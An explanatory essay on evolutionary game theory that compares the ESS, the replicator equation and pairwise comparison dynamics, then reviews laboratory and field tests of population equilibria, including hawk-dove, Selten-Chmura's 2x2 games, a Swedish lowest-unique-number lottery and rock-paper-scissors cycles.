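The evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) was meant to identify states to which a population returns after a small disturbance, but its definition compares payoffs without specifying how the population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker proved that the population does return under the replicator equation if the ESS is regular. When people meet in random pairs, an ESS is regular if every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use.

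The converse is false, because a population may return to a state that is not an ESS. Taylor and Jonker's example includes this game:

| Own strategy | Opponent plays S₁ | Opponent plays S₂ | Opponent plays S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| S₂ | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| S₃ | 1 | 4 | 3 |

At the mixed equilibrium, about 43 per cent play S₁, 31 per cent S₂ and 26 per cent S₃. Suppose invaders make up a tenth of the population, of whom 18 in 35 play S₁ and the rest play S₂. The invaders' average payoff is 2.438 and the incumbents' is 2.436, so the equilibrium is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). But the invaders who play S₁ earn only 2.363, while those who play S₂ earn 2.517. If each invader always plays one strategy, the S₂-players multiply faster, the group's mix changes and it loses its advantage, and the population spirals back to the equilibrium. The group could keep its advantage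 only if its mix stayed the same, for example because every invader randomized in those proportions and passed the habit on. An ESS must therefore resist coordinated groups that never arise when each individual always plays one strategy.

If S₂ earns slightly more than 3 against itself, this equilibrium becomes unstable, and the population can settle into a permanent cycle around it. The population returns to this cycle after a small disturbance, unlike with the cycles of buyers and sellers.

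An analyst rarely knows exactly how people revise their strategies, so it helps that the ESS test also works for other processes. Sandholm proved in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* that a regular ESS is asymptotically stable when people switch to best replies, and under several kinds of process in which they compare payoffs. He argues that, together with existing results on imitation, this makes a regular ESS a sufficient condition for recovery in general. But Friedman found that an ESS need not be stable in his broader class of processes, and Taylor and Jonker showed that it can be unstable when whole generations replace each other at once. In a game where the smooth path spirals gently inward, the population moves a full step in its current direction each generation before it can turn, so it ends up slightly further from the equilibrium.

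### Comparing two strategies at a time

Pure imitation can leave a population at a state that is not an equilibrium because people consider only strategies that others use. Suppose instead that a person who gets a chance to revise picks a strategy at random from the list of possible strategies. They compare what it would earn with what their own strategy earns, and if it would earn more, they switch with a probability proportional to the gain. The shares then follow

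dx_s/dt = Σ x_t[u(s,x) − u(t,x)]₊ − x_s Σ [u(t,x) − u(s,x)]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first sum counts people who take up s, and the second counts those who give it up. M. J. Smith used this process to study drivers choosing routes through a road network. Sandholm places it in a family called pairwise comparison dynamics, in which people switch only to strategies that earn more than their current one. The exact probabilities don't matter for the main result, that the stationary states are exactly the Nash equilibria.

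At a Nash equilibrium, everyone already uses a strategy that earns the most, so nobody switches and the shares stay constant. Every stationary state is also a Nash equilibrium. In such a state, nobody gives up a strategy that earns the most, so its share can stay constant only if nobody switches to it. But if anyone used a strategy that earned less, some of them would eventually compare the two and switch, so everyone must already be earning the most.

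Sandholm compares several processes by what people need to know and where the population can rest:

| How people revise | What they need to know | Stationary exactly at Nash equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random person who earns more | Their own payoff and that person's | No |
| Switch to a best reply | Which strategy is best, however small its lead | Yes |
| Make a noisy logit choice | The payoffs of all strategies | No |
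| Switch to a random strategy if it beats the population's average | That strategy's payoff and the average | Yes |
| Switch to a random strategy if it beats their own | The payoffs of those two strategies | Yes |

Best replies require precise knowledge of payoffs because a tiny change in them can reverse everyone's choice. Under Smith's rule, a tiny difference in payoffs causes only a few switches, so the model remains roughly accurate even if people sometimes miss small differences. The average payoff may also be hard to learn unless somebody publishes it.

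Even if people mostly imitate others, the stationary states are again exactly the Nash equilibria as long as people occasionally compare their strategy with one from the full list. Imitation and comparison both tend to move people toward strategies that earn more, so one cannot cancel the other. In a population of Doves, someone making such a comparison discovers Hawk, and others then copy it.

This fills a gap in Nash's mass-action reading, because participants no longer have to learn the payoffs of all their strategies. Constant shares still imply an equilibrium when participants compare only two payoffs at a time and accept any improvement. They must still judge the alternative correctly. A driver can look up the delay on another road, but someone who has always chosen Out may have no way to learn the payoff from In.

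The result also leaves open whether the shares will become constant. Sandholm shows that in standard rock-paper-scissors, Smith's process reaches equal thirds from every starting point, while the replicator equation produces endless cycles. Whether a population settles can therefore depend on how people revise their strategies.

In some games, many different processes lead to equilibrium. These include potential games, in which a single function of the population state rises whenever people move toward strategies that earn more. In the coordination game, the average payoff p² + (1 − p)² is such a function. It is lowest at the even split and highest when everyone plays the same strategy, so a population that leaves the even split keeps moving toward one of the pure equilibria. In single-population hawk-dove, the function is p − p², which peaks at one half. The population therefore moves toward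 one half, even though the average payoff, 1 − 2p², is highest when everyone plays Dove. Sandholm shows that road networks also have a potential function, because an extra driver on one route delays drivers on another exactly as much as an extra driver on that route delays drivers on the first.

But he also notes that in some games no reasonable process reaches equilibrium from every starting point. In those games, Nash's assumption that each strategy has a stable average frequency may be false.

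## What experiments with matched populations show

Only observation can settle whether real people reach stable shares and whether those shares are an equilibrium. To test the population reading, an experimenter must have a group of people play one game for money many times, each time against a new random opponent, so that habits have time to form. The experimenter then compares the share of the group using each strategy with the equilibrium share, or checks whether anyone could still gain by switching.

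A population can be at a mixed equilibrium even if no individual randomizes. Finding that subjects rarely change strategy is therefore evidence against individual randomization, but not against a population equilibrium.

### Hawk-dove with one population and with two

Oprea and colleagues tested the prediction that a single hawk-dove population settles at the mixed equilibrium while two populations move to a pure equilibrium. In their game, a Hawk earns 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove, and a Dove earns 3 against a Hawk and 9 against a Dove. The two strategies earn the same when two thirds of opponents play Hawk.

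There were eight sessions, seven with twelve students and one with ten, and each had twenty two-minute periods. Subjects could switch strategy at any moment, and they continuously earned their average payoff against their possible opponents. In ten of the periods, everyone played everyone else. In the other ten, the software split the same people into two halves that played only each other. The instructions described both arrangements, but subjects did not know which one they were in.

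With one population, the average share of Hawks reached 67 per cent within seconds and stayed near that level. With two populations, the Hawk shares of the two halves differed by 60 percentage points on average by the end of a period, compared with 23 points when everyone played everyone. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 21 points between two arbitrary halves of a mixed population. The subjects in the two-population game moved toward an equilibrium that pays one half 15 and the other half 3, although the half receiving 3 had good reason to resist.

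The two halves did not fully separate into Hawks and Doves. On average, one person in the more hawkish half still played Dove, and one or two in the other half still played Hawk. The payoffs help to explain why more people held out in the dovish half. If five in six play Hawk in the hawkish half and one in four in the dovish half, a Dove in the hawkish half would gain 3.75 points by switching, but a Hawk in the dovish half would gain only 1.5.

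In the single population, only about 60 per cent of subjects were using the strategy with the higher payoff at any given moment. This is weak evidence against the theory, because Hawk and Dove then had almost the same payoff and subjects gained little by choosing the better one. Most subjects also seem to have specialized in one strategy instead of mixing.

The length of an experiment can determine its result. Oprea and colleagues summarize a 1996 study by Friedman, in which groups played hawk-dove for only 10 to 16 rounds. With two populations, play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in 14 per cent. The populations probably had not had time to leave the mixed equilibrium, so these data do not show that two populations settle there.

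What subjects see also affects how they play. Arigapudi and colleagues point out that the displays in Oprea's experiment and in the hawk-dove experiment by Benndorf and colleagues showed everyone the exact current payoff of each strategy. The Benndorf experiment also ended near a pure equilibrium when the two populations played only each other. Few people outside a laboratory have such a display. Even with one, 10 to 20 per cent of the subjects in a 2019 attacker-defender experiment by Daniel Stephenson switched from a better strategy to a worse one.

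### Twelve games and a disputed ranking

The largest of these laboratory tests is less kind to Nash equilibrium. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, had 864 students in Bonn play twelve games, each of which has a single equilibrium with both strategies in use on both sides. Every subject played one game for 200 rounds in a fixed role. A group consisted of four people in each role, and the computer rematched them at random every round. Subjects knew the payoff table and learned their opponent's choice and payoff after each round. Twelve groups played each of the first six games, which are constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Their average shares were:

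| Game | Up, equilibrium | Up, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 90.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 21.7% | 72.7% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 19.8% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 28.6% | 81.8% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 32.7% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 45.5% | 44.5% | 63.6% | 59.6% |

Player 1 chooses between Up and Down, and player 2 between Left and Right. The share playing Left was below its equilibrium value in every game, by as much as 22 percentage points.

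How serious a miss of 22 points is depends on what it costs. Game 1 has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Against the observed shares, Left earned player 2 an average of 8.92 points and Right earned 8.79. Many people chose Right too often, but they gave up only 0.13 points each time, about a fifth of a euro cent. Player 1's shares were almost exactly the equilibrium shares, yet Up earned 6.90 and Down 9.31, so each choice of Up earned 2.41 points less than Down would have. Averaged over all rounds, people in role 1 earned 0.19 points less than their best reply would have earned, and people in role 2 earned 0.04 less, out of about 9. The population was therefore close to equilibrium in terms of what its members could gain by choosing differently, even though its shares were well away from equilibrium.

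Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with four alternatives. In action sampling equilibrium, people rely on a few observations of their opponents' actions, and in payoff sampling equilibrium, they rely on a few observations of their own payoffs. Quantal response equilibrium was included in its noisy logit form. Impulse balance equilibrium assumes that after each round people feel a pull toward the strategy that would have earned more, with losses counting double. It predicts the shares of each strategy at which the pulls in both directions are equal on average. In the original ranking, impulse balance came first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash.

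The ranking contained mistakes. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (2009, published as a comment in 2011) and found that Nash clearly fits worst and the other four concepts do about equally well. This surprised them because the four are so different. They also applied the concepts to older experiments and found that the rivals of impulse balance fit better than it did once they, too, gave extra weight to losses.

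Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepting the corrections but not the whole conclusion. With a different statistical test, both sampling concepts still beat quantal response over all 108 groups, and no comparison favoured quantal response. On the point about losses, they replied that the advantage came from a single game, and that in their own much larger data set, extra weight on losses made Nash and both sampling concepts fit worse.

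Their best argument is that the rival theories have adjustable parameters whose best-fitting values vary widely across the data sets in the comment. The sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling, and the quantal response parameter ranged from 0, which means choosing at random, to 3.62. A theory that needs a new sample size for each set of games describes behaviour after the fact and does not predict it. The data firmly support the view, shared by both sides, that exact Nash shares are a poor prediction for these games, but they give much weaker grounds for choosing a replacement.

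### A lottery with 50,000 players

Laboratory groups are small, whereas Nash's argument is most natural for large populations. In 2007 the Swedish gambling agency ran a daily game in which people picked a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and whoever picked the lowest number that nobody else had picked won. According to the blog post *Learning to play* (2014), each try cost 10 kronor and the prize was around 100,000. *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (Östling, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared the choices with an equilibrium for a population whose size varies randomly each day, following a Poisson distribution.

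That equilibrium is easier to describe than one might expect. Let λ_k be the average number of people who pick k. Someone who picks k wins if nobody else picks it and no lower number has exactly one taker. For k and k + 1 to give the same chance of winning, the averages must satisfy

exp(λ_{k+1}) = exp(λ_k) − λ_k.

Adding this up over all the numbers gives, very nearly, exp(λ_1) = n + 1, where n is the average number of players. For the lottery n was 53,783, so at equilibrium about eleven people pick 1, about ten pick 2,500, about eight pick 5,000, and almost nobody picks anything above 5,520.

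Hardly any player can have worked out the equilibrium. In *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, an earlier version of the study, Wang and Östling report that in the early rounds people picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. Play then moved toward the equilibrium to a degree that surprised the researchers. A scaled-down laboratory version of the game showed a similar pattern.

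This fits Nash's picture of participants who learn without understanding the game, but not his account of how they learn. At equilibrium each pick wins once in 53,784 tries, so nobody could have used their own winnings to compare numbers over the seven weeks of the study. They must have used other information, most plausibly the winning numbers. The lottery is evidence that a large population can approach a complicated set of equilibrium shares, but it doesn't test the effects of random matching, because everyone plays in the same game each day.

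### Pooling people who differ

Penalty kicks in football are a popular field test of mixed strategies. A kicker who shoots to both sides should score equally often on each, since otherwise he would gain by using the better side more. But most kickers take few penalties, so researchers are tempted to pool many players' kicks.

Suppose one kicker scores with 90 per cent of his shots on either side and shoots right four times in five. A weaker kicker scores with 60 per cent on either side and shoots right one time in five. Neither would gain by changing how often he shoots to each side. If each takes 100 shots, their pooled success rate is 84 per cent on the right and 66 per cent on the left, and a researcher using the pooled rates would wrongly reject equilibrium.

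Pooling can also hide mistakes. If one kicker scores 90 per cent on the right and 70 on the left, another has the opposite record, and both divide their shots evenly, the pooled success rate is 80 per cent on each side. The data look like an equilibrium, although both kickers should change how they divide their shots. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose focused their 2002 study of professional penalties on the problem of differences between players.

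In *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, an earlier version of Sentana (2025), treating different opponents as the same produced false rejections of equilibrium. The 2025 version, *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided this by having junior players face the same opponents repeatedly, which produced enough kicks to examine each pair separately. The results were consistent with equilibrium. However, the experiment tests a different claim from the population reading. The kicker and goalkeeper know each other, so each has to be unpredictable, which members of an anonymous population don't have to be.

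Pooling data across groups can mislead in the same way. In a two-population hawk-dove game whose mixed equilibrium is 50 per cent Hawks in each role, owners might all play Hawk and intruders all play Dove in half the groups, with the reverse in the other half. The average across groups would then match the mixed equilibrium, even though no group is at it. With the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, the mixed equilibrium has 67 per cent Hawks, so an average of 50 per cent would not match it.

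### Pooling moments that differ

Averages over time can mislead in the same way. For *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran eleven sessions with eight subjects each. Each session had 25 three-minute periods, during which subjects continuously earned their payoff against the average strategy of the rest of the group. A coloured map on the screen showed the current payoff of every possible mixture.

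The payoffs came in a stable version, in which people who move toward best replies should approach the equilibrium, and an unstable version, in which they should circle it forever. In both, a quarter of the population plays Rock at equilibrium, a quarter Paper and half Scissors, and everyone earns 48. When subjects could change their strategies continuously but only gradually, the averages were:

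| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| Stable version | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.03 |
| Unstable version | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.08 |

By these averages, both populations were nearly at equilibrium, but they were not at equilibrium from second to second. In a typical period, the groups circled the equilibrium ten or twelve times. When the experimenters reversed the order in which the strategies beat one another, the groups circled in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts.

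The cycles in the stable version should have died out, but they only became smaller. Groups stayed about 0.1 away from equilibrium, measured as the straight-line distance between the actual and equilibrium shares. Even at that distance, players can gain by switching. With 32 per cent Rock, 18 per cent Paper and 50 per cent Scissors, for example, Scissors earns 43.0 and Paper 52.2, so half the population could gain nine points by switching to Paper. The averages in the table do not show gains of that size.

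Whether researchers find cycles depends on how they look for them. Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the diagram of possible shares and counted how often the population crossed it in each direction. In the stable version with instant adjustment, it crossed 24.1 times per period one way and 5.8 times the other. When subjects instead chose simultaneously in 20 separate rounds, the stable version showed no significant tendency in either direction. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It corrects two mathematical mistakes in the counting method and reports significant cycles in all the versions with separate rounds. Earlier experiments with simultaneous rounds had reported weak cycles or none, which may be due more to their methods than to how their subjects behaved.

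### Small groups and weak tests

Even with random rematching, a group of eight people is not equivalent to a large population. Each of Selten and Chmura's subjects had only four possible opponents and met each of them about 50 times, although the instructions gave the impression that there were fifteen other participants. Subjects in such a small group might have reason to think about how their choices affect later rounds.

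The design allows a partial check of whether subjects were trying to cooperate. Selten and Chmura made six further games by adding a constant to player 1's payoffs whenever player 2 chooses Right, and to player 2's payoffs whenever player 1 chooses Up. This leaves every best reply and the Nash equilibrium unchanged, but lets each player help the other. If subjects were trying to cooperate, Up and Right should both become more common. In the altered version of game 1, Up rose from 7.9 to 14.1 per cent and Right from 31.0 to 43.6 per cent. Across the six pairs of games, though, Up rose in five and Right in only three. Some subjects may have tried to cooperate, but this cannot explain the departures from equilibrium in the constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

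Playing the same opponent repeatedly can also bring play closer to equilibrium. Selten and Chmura suggest that two people who play a zero-sum game against each other a hundred times will worry about being predictable, which may push them toward the equilibrium mixture. Repeated meetings can therefore bias a test in either direction. In Friedman's 1996 experiments, behaviour that evolutionary theory does not predict was more likely in single populations of fewer than six, which suggests a rough minimum population size.

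Group size also limits which theories a test can tell apart. In Oprea's single-population game, Nash equilibrium predicts eight Hawks in a group of twelve. If people best-replied to random samples of two or five opponents, the sampling equilibrium would have about 62 per cent Hawks, or seven and a half in twelve. Separating 62 from 67 per cent by two standard errors takes around 400 independent choices. Thousands of recorded choices from the same 94 people may not amount to 400 independent ones, because a subject who always plays Hawk adds little information after the first few rounds. For the same reason, Selten and Chmura based their tests on 108 independent groups rather than 172,800 individual decisions.

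Choosing a game for which the theories predict different results helps more in telling them apart than collecting more data. In Selten and Chmura's sixth game, where the equilibrium is near an even split, all five theories came close to the observed shares. Arigapudi and colleagues propose a hawk-dove experiment with two populations in which subjects see only what their own opponents do. In the earlier example with severe injuries and unequal samples, sampling leads to 37 per cent Hawks on both sides. The mixed Nash equilibrium has 17 per cent, and the pure equilibria have all Hawks on one side and none on the other. These predictions are far enough apart that a few dozen people in each role could be enough to show which is nearest.
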